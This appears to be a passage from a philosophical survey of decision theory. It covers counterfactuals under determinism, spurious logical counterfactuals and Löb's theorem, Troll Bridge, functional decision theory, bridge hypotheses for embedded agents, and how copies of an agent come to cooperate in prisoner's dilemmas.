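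McNamara thinks the mistake is to expect one account of the nearest world to suit every decision. It can be right to say that Caesar would have used nuclear weapons if he had fought in Korea, or that he would have used catapults, depending on whether the conversation is about modern weapons or about Caesar's. McNamara proposes that each context raises a question, which must have the same answer in the nearest world as in the actual one. The question can only be about things that the agent's act doesn't cause.

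In the bet on the laws, the question is whether D is true, so every supposed world agrees with the actual one about D, and endorsing D is worth 0.99. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the opaque box, so every supposed world agrees with the actual one about that amount, and the theory recommends taking both boxes.

McNamara's version of the bet on the past concerns a proposition about the distant past that, together with D, determines that you leave your hand down. It raises two questions, whether that proposition is true and whether D is true. If you hold the answers to both fixed, one of your acts is sometimes impossible. McNamara therefore holds fixed only what the two questions have in common, which here is nothing. The theory then gives a counterfactual the same credence that EDT gives its outcome conditional on the act, so it recommends leaving your hand down.

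People do evaluate counterfactuals differently in different conversations, which is a point in the theory's favour. But a decision theory needs a rule for which questions count. Elga, who suggests an approach of this kind, sees supplying that rule as its main challenge, especially when a single problem combines Elga's two cases. If a question counts because someone is attending to it, then merely mentioning the laws to her could change what she ought to do without changing her credences or desires.

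Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* challenges a different part of the proof. Elga gives the agent the same credences in both cases, but the agent may no longer have them when she acts, because thinking about the prizes can change what she expects to do. Suppose you live in Hoboken and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left you $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that you would go. If your credence that she predicted you would stay is 0.75, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. You therefore lean towards staying, which makes you more confident that she predicted it, and this continues until you are nearly certain that you will stay and that she predicted it.

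Suppose instead that the predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she predicted that you would stay, and has left $5 in Secaucus either way. This is a Newcomb problem, so CDT recommends going to Secaucus. As you make up your mind to go, you become nearly certain that she predicted you would go. You started with the same credences in both problems and ended with different ones. Fusco argues that a causal decision theorist can similarly move towards raising her hand in the bet on the laws and towards leaving it down in Newcomb on the past.

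Elga might insist that you face both problems at the same time, with a single set of credences. Fusco answers that you would then face a third problem, in which the payoffs are added together. In that problem, leaving your hand down is better in every state only if *T* is larger than the prize for being right about D, so CDT does not already require it.

This is a good reply to the proof that uses two cases, but it doesn't remove the difficulty in the version that uses one. Suppose you face only the bet on the laws and have become almost certain that you will raise your hand. Your credence in D is 0.9, so your credence in H is now about 0.9 or higher. To work out what you would get by leaving your hand down, you have to suppose that you leave it down. If your credence in D stays at 0.9 under that supposition, your credence in H falls to 0.1 or less. So you still can't hold both the laws and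 the past fixed, however you came to have these credences.

### What the agent sets aside while deliberating

If the woman is confident of a particular deterministic theory, Elga's result shows that she cannot ask what each act would bring while leaving the probabilities of all her beliefs about physics the same whichever act she supposes. This rules out one way a naturalist might have hoped she could compare her acts. Lewis gives up the exact truth of the laws just before the act, and Dorr gives up the exact state of the past. Williamson and Sandgren can keep both the laws and the past, but their first proposal requires her to imagine something impossible. Joyce keeps both by denying that she is making an ordinary choice when her payoffs depend on them. EDT and Kment's theory have her suppose only what she thinks possible, but they let her credences about the past change with the act she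 is considering.

The last of these fits best with the kind of naturalism Herrmann wants, because the agent never has to imagine a world that her own physics excludes. Its drawback is that she sometimes has to give up $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. Whether that is acceptable depends on the old dispute between the two rules, which determinism makes sharper but doesn't settle.

For most decisions, the woman doesn't have to choose between the theories. The ten is worth more than the five whether she imagines a stray nerve impulse this morning or a slightly different arrangement of atoms in 1900, so determinism alone doesn't prevent her from evaluating the act she won't perform. The theories disagree only when her payoff depends on the facts that fix her choice, or on a prediction based on them.

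## Choosing when the agent knows its own program

An agent who believes in determinism can still imagine a consistent world in which she acts differently, as long as she lets the past or the laws of nature differ. A computer program that has read its own code can't do this. Suppose that the code, run on everything the program has observed, returns "five". This is a mathematical fact, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336. Changing the laws of nature would alter neither the sum nor what the code returns for that input. A damaged machine might print "ten", but it would no longer be running that program.

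Jessica Taylor describes a robot that learns its source code and then chooses act X, believing that it could have chosen Y. Later it runs a copy of the code, which returns X. If the robot still holds that it could have chosen Y, it seems to have to posit a world in which the same code returned Y. A claim about such a world is a logical counterfactual, a counterfactual whose condition is logically impossible.

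Ordinary logic doesn't help with these claims, because "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, which makes it true whenever A is false. If the program never takes the ten, then "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true, and so is "if I take the ten, I get a million dollars". Conditional probability doesn't help either, because the probability of B given A is P(A and B) / P(A), which is 0/0 when A is certain not to happen.

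In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) illustrate the problem with a program that always returns "Low". The acts High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. Anyone can prove that this program never returns Med, and therefore that if it returns Med, it gets 3. Someone who rates acts by what she can prove about them may then conclude that Med was the program's best act. It is also unclear what it means to ask what would have happened if such a program had "chosen" High. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent too.

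A program can run into these problems just by knowing its own code, even if it hasn't yet worked out what it will do.

### A program that takes the five

Demski and Garrabrant show this with a program that chooses between the two bills. Let A be the number it returns and U the number of dollars it gets. If A = 10 then U = 10, and if A = 5 then U = 5. The program has its own code and the code for this small world, and it works as follows.

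- It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = *x*, and if A = 10 then U = *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10.
- If it finds a proof of one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it returns 5.
- Otherwise it returns 10.

One would expect it to return 10, but if the search is long enough, it returns 5. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems that can do arithmetic and can describe their own proofs. One might expect such a system to prove, for every sentence P, that if P has a proof then P is true. Löb showed that it can prove this only for sentences it can prove anyway. With □ for "it is provable that", the theorem is

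□(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, a system that could prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" could also prove that 0 = 1. The theorem is usually used to show what a system can't do, but here it gives a proof of the sentence P, "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof within reach of the search.
2. The program then finds a proof that puts the five ahead, so it returns 5.
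3. It gets five dollars, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't return 10, so the second half is true as well, because its condition is false.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. This follows from the code, so the system can prove it.
6. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
7. The program finds it and takes the five.

Each of these steps is correct. "If I take the ten, I get nothing" is true in the logician's sense, but only because the program takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and the more general problem "spurious counterfactuals".

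Experience won't correct the error, because the program never takes the ten and so never observes the payoff. *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes a delivery robot that guarantees the shortest route and takes an hour. The customer produces a route that would have taken 15 minutes. The robot replies that that route would have taken six hours, and nobody can check this claim against what happened, because the robot didn't go that way.

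The program in the example is slightly rigged, because it returns 5 when it finds a proof and 10 by default. A fairer program would look for any proofs of what the two acts pay and choose the act with the higher proven payoff. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the ten, because the true payoffs are easy to prove. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. If proving the true payoffs took a very long calculation, the program might find a spurious proof first.

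Adding uncertainty doesn't reliably help. No real machine can be sure that its hardware will work, so a program that always goes left might assign a small probability to going right. But if it would go right only after a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, it will expect going right to be followed by the other effects of the damage. It then avoids going right because of those effects rather than because of where the path leads.

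Spurious counterfactuals also affect agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. A logical inductor derives these probabilities from a simulated market in which traders bet on the statements. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains that a trader can make an act look bad by placing bets that count only if the agent takes that act. The agent then avoids the act, so the bets never count. The trader therefore loses nothing and can place the same kind of bets in the next round.

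One could instead make the program take each act at random now and then, so that it learns the results. This often works, but an act taken at random can have different results from the same act taken predictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a program applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. The interviewer would never hire a program that routinely stole, but might overlook a rare random theft, so theft could look profitable in the program's experiments.

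The example interests Demski and Garrabrant because it is unclear how the program should compare its acts, even though it knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger sum. They aren't worried that intelligent machines will take the wrong bill. People seem to manage without a theory. A woman who knows that she will take the ten may think that she would take the five only if she were blind. That prediction is odd but harmless, because it is about the worse act.

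### Defying one's own proofs

The standard repair is the chicken rule. If the program proves that it won't take an act, it immediately takes that act.

The rule blocks the second step of the argument above. Suppose the system could prove P, which implies that taking the ten pays nothing. It can also prove that taking the ten pays ten. From these it could prove that the program won't take the ten, and the rule would then make the program take it. So a proof of P no longer makes P true, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. If the system is consistent, it can't prove that the program won't take the ten.

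Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that gets a similar result without a separate rule. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first act it can prove would lead to the outcome it is considering. Spurious proofs can only make an act look better to this program, so they can't make it reject the ten. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the program reliably finds the best act for which it can prove an outcome. This works only when the program is choosing for itself. If it evaluated the program that always returns "Low", it could still conclude that Med was best.

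### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a case in which these repairs fail. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying is worth 0, but a troll will blow up the bridge, at a value of −10, if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the first version, the agent counts as doing so if it crosses and its logic is inconsistent. Its logic is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which almost every mathematician believes to be consistent, so crossing is safe. The agent takes whichever act it can prove has the highest payoff, and it reasons as follows.

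1. Suppose that I can prove that crossing brings −10, and that I cross anyway.
2. Given my code, I cross only if I have also proved that crossing brings something better.
3. I have then proved two different payoffs for an act I actually take, so my logic is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if I can prove that crossing brings −10, then crossing does bring −10.
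6. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that crossing brings −10.

The agent therefore doesn't cross the bridge. That decision is defensible for an agent that acts only on proofs, because a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. But the agent seems wrong to be certain that the bridge would blow up, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

In a second version, the agent has probabilities and an explicit chicken rule, which makes it cross if its probability of crossing is zero. Otherwise it usually takes the act with the higher expected value. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. The agent concludes from a similar proof that crossing would be a disaster, and it would still refuse to cross if the explosion meant losing only a millionth of a unit. If it instead thought that crossing was 99 per cent likely to be safe,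 crossing would be worth about 9.9. Staying put is clearly the wrong decision.

Random exploration doesn't solve the problem if the troll also counts a random crossing as dumb. Demski reports that an agent based on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, before it finds the proof and stops crossing.

One reader of the post thought that the agent's reasoning was sane. The reader argued that an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own reasoning is consistent, which only an inconsistent system can prove. Demski replied that a chess player can't tell that a move is insane until she has worked out what it leads to. Otherwise her reasoning might be circular, with the move looking insane only because she avoids it, and her avoiding it only because it looks insane. This answer seems right. The reader's defence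 also doesn't fit the second version, because an agent that uses probabilities doesn't need a proof that crossing is safe.

Demski compares the case to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to EDT. In that example, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. EDT seems to advise against smoking, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. The agent at the bridge similarly treats crossing as evidence of a fault in its own logic.

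The program fails at the bridge if it uses the chicken rule, but dropping the rule leaves it open to spurious proofs. Another proposal was to use proof length to separate real consequences of a false statement from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against this with a similar case, in which one act yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and any other act yields 5.

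In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski later proposed that there is no single correct procedure for working out logical counterfactuals, just as there is no single correct set of starting credences. Rational beliefs about them only have to meet a few coherence conditions. The agent could then prove the material conditional "if I cross, I get −10" and still expect that crossing would be fine. This blocks the bridge argument but leaves open what the agent should expect from an act it has never taken.

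### Functional decision theory

Both failures come from treating an act as information about the world. *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* objects to this in general, arguing that an agent shouldn't infer how good a choice is from the fact that it makes that choice. Pearl's interventions block this inference because they cut a variable off from its usual causes. CDT can use them to set the agent's physical act. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set something more abstract, the output of the agent's decision function.

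Functional decision theorists regard a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that the agent computes. The agent asks which output of that function would have the best results. If other people or machines compute the same function, she imagines their outputs changing along with her own.

Their first example is a prisoner's dilemma between two people who reason identically. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. CDT recommends defecting, because one twin's act has no effect on the other's and defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever the other does. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends cooperating, because the twins are like two calculators working out 6288 + 1048 on opposite sides of the world. An agent who imagines one calculator giving a different answer should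 imagine the other giving it too.

In Newcomb's problem, the being that predicts your choice has a model of your decision function. FDT therefore lets the prediction vary with your choice and recommends taking one box, as EDT does. But it recommends smoking in the lesion case, because a lesion doesn't compute anyone's decision function. In symbols, FDT chooses the *a* that maximises

E(V | do(F = *a*)),

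where V is the value of the result, F is the output of the agent's own function, and "do" marks an intervention. To get CDT, one replaces F with the agent's physical act.

FDT gives the right answer about the two bills. If the program hypothetically sets its output to "ten", it calculates a payoff of ten dollars, even if it can prove that its output is really "five". But to use the formula, the agent needs a diagram showing what else would change if the function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares assume the agent already has this diagram. They admit that nobody knows how to construct it in general, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

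They describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical", pointing out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if some unsettled conjecture were false, although it may well be true. The comparison doesn't go far enough, because an FDT agent may know exactly what its function returns and still have to suppose that it returns something else. The mathematician is unsure about the conjecture, and she no longer needs to suppose it false once she has proved it.

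Asking "what if I had used a different function?" instead doesn't help. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is about the function the agent actually uses. To make the prediction match the choice, the agent would have to imagine that the predictor expected the actual function to behave like the new one, which brings back the original supposition.

Physical interventions are easier to understand than changes to a function's output because people can carry them out, for example by turning up a thermostat and seeing what happens to the room. Nobody can change a function's output to see what happens to the rest of mathematics. If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, would 6289 + 1048 be 7338, or would it still be 7337? The rules of arithmetic connect every sum to every other, so it isn't obvious where the change would stop.

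Programs raise the same question. Soares and Fallenstein mention an opponent whose program is a disguised copy of the agent's, perhaps written in another programming language. Another opponent does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. A third might run a program that doesn't refer to the agent's but tends to give the same output. A general account would have to specify how each opponent's output changes when the agent supposes a different output for its own program.

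### Recent attempts to define the supposition

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies learning agents that are part of their own environment. Game theorists usually assume that if one player changed her policy, the other players' policies would stay the same. This paper instead includes possible connections between the agents' policies in the problem. Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma can then be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player would do better by changing her policy, given those connections. The paper makes the missing piece more precise, but the theorist still has to provide the connections, just as someone has to provide the diagram for FDT.

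*Operationalizing FDT* proposes getting the diagram by looking at which mathematical facts are evidence for which others, using the agent's probabilities from before it knew the answers. Another suggestion is to count two facts as connected if their shortest proofs share parts. A reader objected that having a proof of one fact never makes another fact harder to prove, so this test can't show that one fact counts against another.

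The post also defines how the agent should suppose a decision once it has the diagram. The agent forgets any observations that depend on its decision, cuts the decision off from whatever it depends on, and then assumes that it decides one way or the other. It has to forget because some things that depend on the output of its function may already have happened. Suppose a driver rescues people from the desert only if she predicts that they will pay her when they reach town. A passenger deciding whether to pay already knows that she rescued him, even though the rescue depended on his decision. The method starts with an intuitive guess at the diagram, and the post admits that a proper formalisation would have to eliminate this guesswork.

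In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2026) doubts that there is anything to formalise. Taylor points out that a system like Peano arithmetic proves every true statement that a given program halts with a given output, so supposing that the program returns something else contradicts a theorem. Taylor concludes that the problem is badly posed and that FDT, which depends on such suppositions, is ill-defined.

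The contradiction alone may not establish this, since Williamson and Sandgren's impossible worlds also contain contradictions. But their impossibility is limited to a single break at the moment of choice. Mathematical facts don't occur at particular times, so there is no obvious place to put such a break. Until someone proposes another way to limit the contradiction, Taylor seems right that FDT lacks a definition, even if no one has shown that it could never have one.

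### Conditionals without counterfactuals

Taylor had already criticised logical counterfactuals in 2020 and suggested two ways to do without them. The first is counterfactual nonrealism, which holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, only the acts it takes and the observations it makes. While deciding, the agent doesn't know which act it will take, so it can consider what follows if it takes the five and what follows if it takes the ten. It chooses by comparing these conditionals. Herrmann's agent similarly derives her alternatives from her own uncertainty.

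The conditionals are useful only until the program works out that it takes the ten. After that, "if I take the five, I get a million dollars" is trivially true, and the program can no longer use such claims to review its decision. They can also become trivial for an outside observer with more computing power, who may be able to work out the choice before the program does. The program and the observer then have no shared set of alternatives against which to judge the choice. Taylor regards this relativism as the main problem with the view. It makes it hard to say that another agent chose badly, as people often want to.

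Nonrealism also does not by itself protect against spurious proofs. If the program becomes sure that it will take the five before it has finished deciding, its conditionals about the ten become useless. The program probably needs the chicken rule, which leaves it vulnerable to the troll.

In the comments on Taylor's proposal, Demski suggested that a nonrealist should use conditional probabilities instead of the logician's "if". The usual formula for conditional probability is undefined for an act the agent is certain not to take, so Demski favours Hájek's view that conditional probabilities are basic and that the formula describes them only where it is defined. An agent could then have a credence of 0.99 that it gets ten dollars given that it takes the ten, even if it is certain that it won't take the ten. Demski claims that such an agent could handle both the two bills and the bridge. But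 its credences conditional on acts it is certain not to take would come neither from the formula nor from experience, so it would need some other reason to trust them.

### A different choice and a different program

Taylor's second proposal, policy-dependent source code, keeps facts about what would have happened but lets the program vary. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every series of observations the agent might make. The same code can't produce two different policies. The robot learned that it was running code A and chose X. If it had chosen Y instead, it would have had a different policy and therefore different code, B, and it would have seen that its code was B. The world in which it chooses Y is therefore consistent, because nobody in it runs code A and chooses Y.

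On this view, the robot wrongly assumed that what it saw before choosing couldn't depend on its choice, though its code determines both. If the code had been B, the programmers would have written B, and something earlier would have led them to do so. That difference would go back to different initial conditions, laws or random events. This is like Dorr's view that, under determinism, a different act would have meant a different past.

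The proposal deals with the spurious proof, which shows that the program it describes returns 5. When the agent supposes that it takes the ten, it infers that it is running some other program, so the proof doesn't apply. Taylor concludes that the chicken rule is unnecessary. How the proposal handles the bridge is less clear, because that depends on which other program the agent imagines. If it imagines its own code with a special instruction to cross added, the troll might reasonably count that as a dumb reason.

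Demski's main objection was that worlds in which the agent has a different program may be so unlike ours that the agent misjudges its options by considering them. Suppose an agent has chosen between left and right many times, and left has always paid 10. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine being a program that goes right despite this experience. Such programs may exist mostly in worlds where the situation is rare and going right usually pays far more. If right really pays 5, but the agent assigns probability 0.9 to its paying 5 and 0.1 to its paying 100, then it values going right at 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5. This is more than the 10 it expects from going left, so it goes right and gets 5.

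Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals make the agent imagine something even stranger. Suppose the agent is a pure optimiser, a program that always takes the act with the best results by its own standard, and that left is obviously best. If it went right anyway, then either right was best after all, the program was optimising something else, or it was not an optimiser. Keeping the program fixed leaves only the first explanation, which Taylor finds harder to imagine than the agent being wrong about what kind of program it was.

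This is a good account of what an observer should infer if she saw the agent go right, but Demski was asking which world should guide the agent's choice. The most believable explanation of a strange act may describe a world with the wrong payoffs. Demski illustrated this with a series of possible programs. The *N*th program goes right whenever it has had at least *N* turns and has gone right on no more than 1/*N* of them. If a tenth of these programs are in worlds with very high rewards, the agent will keep finding one worth imitating, and may never learn to go left more than about 90 per cent of the time. Demski admitted that this was a loose argument. By the end of the exchange, he found Taylor's proposal more plausible than before but still expected it to fail in this way.

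Taylor accepted that the proposal resembles EDT and thought the left and right case was similar to the smoking lesion. Under both theories, an agent learns from its choice what sort of agent it is, and this affects what it expects to receive. Unlike EDT, Taylor's proposal evaluates whole policies, before taking the agent's observations into account. The difficulty remains, because the choice of a policy can also be evidence about the kind of world that would have produced it.

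The resemblance doesn't matter in the case of the two bills, because a different program would also get ten dollars for taking the ten. The agent can therefore let its own code vary without changing the payoffs. It can't do this in the left and right case, where it would do better to hold fixed what it has learned about the two paths while letting the program vary. But then it must again decide what to hold fixed, a problem that policy-dependent source code was supposed to avoid. Nonrealism avoids this problem but leaves the agent unable to say afterwards that it should have chosen differently. FDT would let the agent say this only if someone could define the supposition on which FDT depends.

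## Finding the agent inside a physical model

An agent may know its own program without knowing where in the world that program runs. A complete physical model of the woman's room would list every event in her eyes, brain and arm, and in the people around her, but it wouldn't mark which events were hers. When she sees that one of the bills is a ten, she should rule out any model in which she doesn't see this. To do so, she has to know which events in each model would be her seeing it. To use a model to work out what would happen if she reached for a bill, she also has to know which events in it would be her reaching.

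Caspar Oesterheld gives a simple case in *Naturalized induction*. An agent thinks that five worlds are equally likely and then makes an observation. Two of the worlds contain no agents, and a third contains none that makes this observation, so the agent rules out all three and gives each of the others a probability of one half. Each remaining world contains exactly one agent who makes the observation, and the two agents take different acts. EDT recommends the act taken in the better world. This is easy once someone has specified which physical events count as making the observation. A world of rocks clearly contains no such events, but a general rule is hard to state because an observation is something like a number or a string of text, and a physical model contains only things like atoms.

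Rob Bensinger named this the problem of "building phenomenological bridges". To solve it, an agent needs a bridge hypothesis, which specifies which physical events are its own observations and actions. A robot's bridge hypothesis might identify its observations with the pattern of charges on a certain camera's sensor and its actions with the current in a certain motor. Naturalised induction needs such a bridge because the learner is part of the world it is learning about.

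### Why AIXI never looks for itself

AIXI doesn't face this task, because its actions and observations come already labelled. Each of its hypotheses is a program that takes in the actions and outputs the observations. One of these programs might simulate a whole physical universe, but it would also need instructions for reading the camera's pixels out of the simulation and feeding the motor commands into it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel call these instructions bridge rules in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. They point out that the laws of physics don't supply bridge rules, because no observer has a special place in physics.

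AIXI gives less weight to longer programs, and Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rules would probably be longer than the laws of physics. An agent like AIXI would therefore initially assign about the same probability to being a clump of dust in space as to being a robot, since a bridge to either takes about as long to write. It would also give far too much weight to some strange exceptions to the laws of physics. "All my pixels are black" is short to describe in terms of AIXI's observations but very long in terms of particles. Suppose that adding "and when all my pixels are black, a constant of nature doubles" makes a program ten bits longer. AIXI then gives this hypothesis about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics, even though it implies that putting a towel over a camera could change the laws of nature.

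With its unlimited computing power, AIXI seems able to learn the right bridge quickly, since a few thousand bits of instructions should cause only a few thousand bits' worth of wrong predictions. Kosoy and Appel argue that practical learners can do much worse. For example, an agent that has to find a password by trial and error needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the password's length. Even AIXI would still take its own existence for granted and be unable to ask why it exists. People, by contrast, count it in favour of the theory of evolution that it explains how they came to exist.

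### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

The choice of bridge can also change what an agent should do. Suppose a physical model contains two machines, Left and Right, which run the same program on the same input and play one round of a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The program has this model and must work out which of the machines' acts are its own.

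| What the agent counts as itself | CDT: cooperate | CDT: defect | EDT: cooperate | EDT: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left only | 2*q* | 2*q* + 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both machines | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Here *q* is the program's credence that Right cooperates. If the program counts only Left as itself, CDT recommends defecting, as it did for the two people who reason identically. If it counts both machines as itself, its act sets both outputs and CDT recommends cooperating, even though the machines are the same in both cases.

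EDT recommends cooperating either way, because Left's cooperating is conclusive evidence that Right cooperates too. But the bridge can change EDT's advice if the agent is unsure which world is actual. Suppose it has a credence of 0.4 in the world with Left and Right, and 0.6 in a world where a single machine runs a slightly different program and plays against a device that always defects. If this machine doesn't count as the agent, nobody in the second world has the agent's observations, so the agent rules that world out and cooperates. If the machine does count, cooperating is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8 and defecting is worth 1, so the agent should defect (assuming its act is no evidence about which world is actual). Yet some philosophers would give the first world extra weight because it contains two copies of the agent. Its probability would then be 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57, and cooperating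 would be worth about 1.14, which is more than defecting.

Oesterheld illustrates this with two similar agents who have the same utility function and are in separate rooms, each with a button. Pressing the first agent's button creates 1 unit of utility, and pressing the second's destroys 50. You know that you are the first agent. If the second also counts as you, you shouldn't press. If she doesn't, CDT recommends pressing, while EDT still recommends not pressing, provided that your acts are strongly correlated. In a second version, the two agents are in different possible worlds. If the agent in the second world doesn't count as you, both theories recommend pressing, because your own existence shows that her world isn't actual. If she counts as you and the worlds are equally likely, pressing is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 50 = −24.5, and both theories recommend against it.

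Oesterheld doubts that there is a correct bridge to find, because nobody seems able to test whether a physical process implements a particular program. One could judge this by how closely the process's results match the program's output. But two sorting methods can give the same output for every input while working quite differently inside, so Oesterheld thinks that matching outputs don't show that two processes have the same experiences. This objection seems more serious for observations than for acts. An agent can take account of everything that varies with its choice, whatever the inner workings of those things, but to rule out worlds it has to know where its own observations occur.

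*Naturalized induction* also explores a way for EDT to avoid the bridge. The agent adds a non-physical version of itself to every possible world, pretends to be that version, and asks what each of its acts would be evidence for in the physical world. In the first button case, the agent doesn't press, because not pressing is evidence that neither physical agent presses. A non-physical agent causes nothing, so CDT would rate all its acts equally good. CDT can therefore use this method only if one changes what counts as a cause, as functional decision theory does. A reader replied in the paper's discussion that an older proposal, updateless decision theory, already worked in much the same way. Updateless decision theory treats an act as the fact that one's source code implements a certain policy.

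The drawback is that the agent never learns anything from its own existence. In the second button case, it refuses to press even if the agent in the other world clearly doesn't run its program. The pretence also puts the agent back outside the physical world, where AIXI was. The agent still has to know how strongly its non-physical version correlates with each physical process, which is much of what a bridge hypothesis was supposed to provide.

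### Acting repeatedly inside an environment

The cases so far involve a single act. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers an agent that alternates between acting and observing. The environment has a hidden state *s* that contains information about the agent and can influence both what it does and what it observes. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is the content of the opaque box. For a single act, as in Newcomb's problem, the act can change the agent's credence in each hidden state under EDT but not under CDT.

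An agent that acts repeatedly also has a policy for its later acts, and under EDT this policy can be evidence about the hidden state too. EDT therefore has two natural extensions, in which the agent conditions either on its next act alone ("what I do next") or on its whole policy ("the kind of agent I am"). CDT has only one, because intervening on later acts cuts them off from the hidden state, so they are no evidence about what the agent will observe next. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same prediction for the next observation as intervening on the next act.

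They illustrate the difference with a version of the smoking lesion in which a parasite makes people fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. EDT recommends not petting a kitten, though petting is pleasant and harmless. Suppose an EDT agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, before knowing whether it will meet a kitten. If the agent conditions on its whole policy, it takes the fact that it wouldn't pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, and doesn't go. If it conditions only on its next act, it lacks this evidence and sees the doctor. CDT recommends seeing the doctor and petting the kitten. Skipping a medical test because of how one would treat a kitten that may never appear looks like a mistake, which is a reason to prefer conditioning only on the next act in EDT.

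Both versions have trouble with a Newcomb problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. They recommend not looking, because the agent will take both boxes once it has seen the contents. CDT is indifferent to looking, but it can lose money in another case. Suppose that before the being makes its prediction, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. CDT recommends signing, because the fine makes taking one box the better choice. The being will predict this and put in the million, so the agent will end up with $700,000. An EDT agent takes one box without the contract and keeps the $300,000. Everitt and colleagues hold that getting the most utility is what counts, and conclude from cases like these that neither theory is the final answer.

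The agent in Everitt and colleagues' model has no trouble finding itself, because its acts and observations come labelled, as AIXI's do. The modeller also decides what belongs in the hidden state, and that choice can change what CDT recommends. They can rewrite any model to have a single hidden state and treat all other uncertainty as chance, without changing the probability of any sequence of acts and observations. This leaves EDT's recommendations unchanged but makes CDT's match those of the version of EDT that conditions on the next act. Everitt and colleagues admit that their agents don't model the environment as containing themselves. If Left and Right run the same source code, a causal diagram leaves out the connection between their outputs, because neither output causes the other.

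### Agents that predict their own acts

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on the version of EDT that conditions on the next act, and adds a model of the agent. Each of its hypotheses, called "universes", assigns a probability to every possible series of the agent's acts and observations, and so describes both how the agent behaves and how the rest of the world responds. After each step, the agent updates its credences in these universes on both what it did and what it saw, whereas AIXI updates only on what it saw.

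To choose an act, the agent finds the policy with the highest expected reward according to the part of its model that predicts observations given an act. This is the "embedded best response". The agent ignores its prediction of its own act at this stage, but the act is still evidence about which universe the agent is in. If Left thinks that Right may be its copy, then Left's cooperating raises the probability of universes in which Right cooperates. The model must give every act a nonzero probability, because predictions conditional on an act with zero probability are undefined.

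The paper gives two reasons for choosing an evidential rule over a causal one. The evidential rule allows kinds of cooperation that CDT excludes, and it suits the prediction models now common in machine learning, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. These are good reasons to find the rule useful, but a defender of CDT could accept both and still deny that Left should treat its own act as evidence about Right.

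One of the results on cooperation concerns a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. The two agents are identical but don't know it, and each cares only about the current round. Each starts with a credence of α that the other is its copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from a wide range of policies. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 whatever the other does. But if the agent's current credence that they are copies is β, its cooperating raises the probability that the other cooperates by β. The other's cooperation is worth 2, so this adds 2β to the agent's expected payoff. Cooperating is therefore better when β is greater than 1/2.

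Suppose α is 0.1. Both agents begin by defecting, but each round in which they act alike is evidence that they are copies. If an independent policy had a 1/8 probability of defecting in all of the first three rounds, β is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/8), or about 0.47, after three rounds. If the probability for four rounds is 1/16, β rises to 0.64 after the fourth, and both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. But they defect forever if they assign enough probability to policies that always defect against a defector, and here 1/9 is enough.

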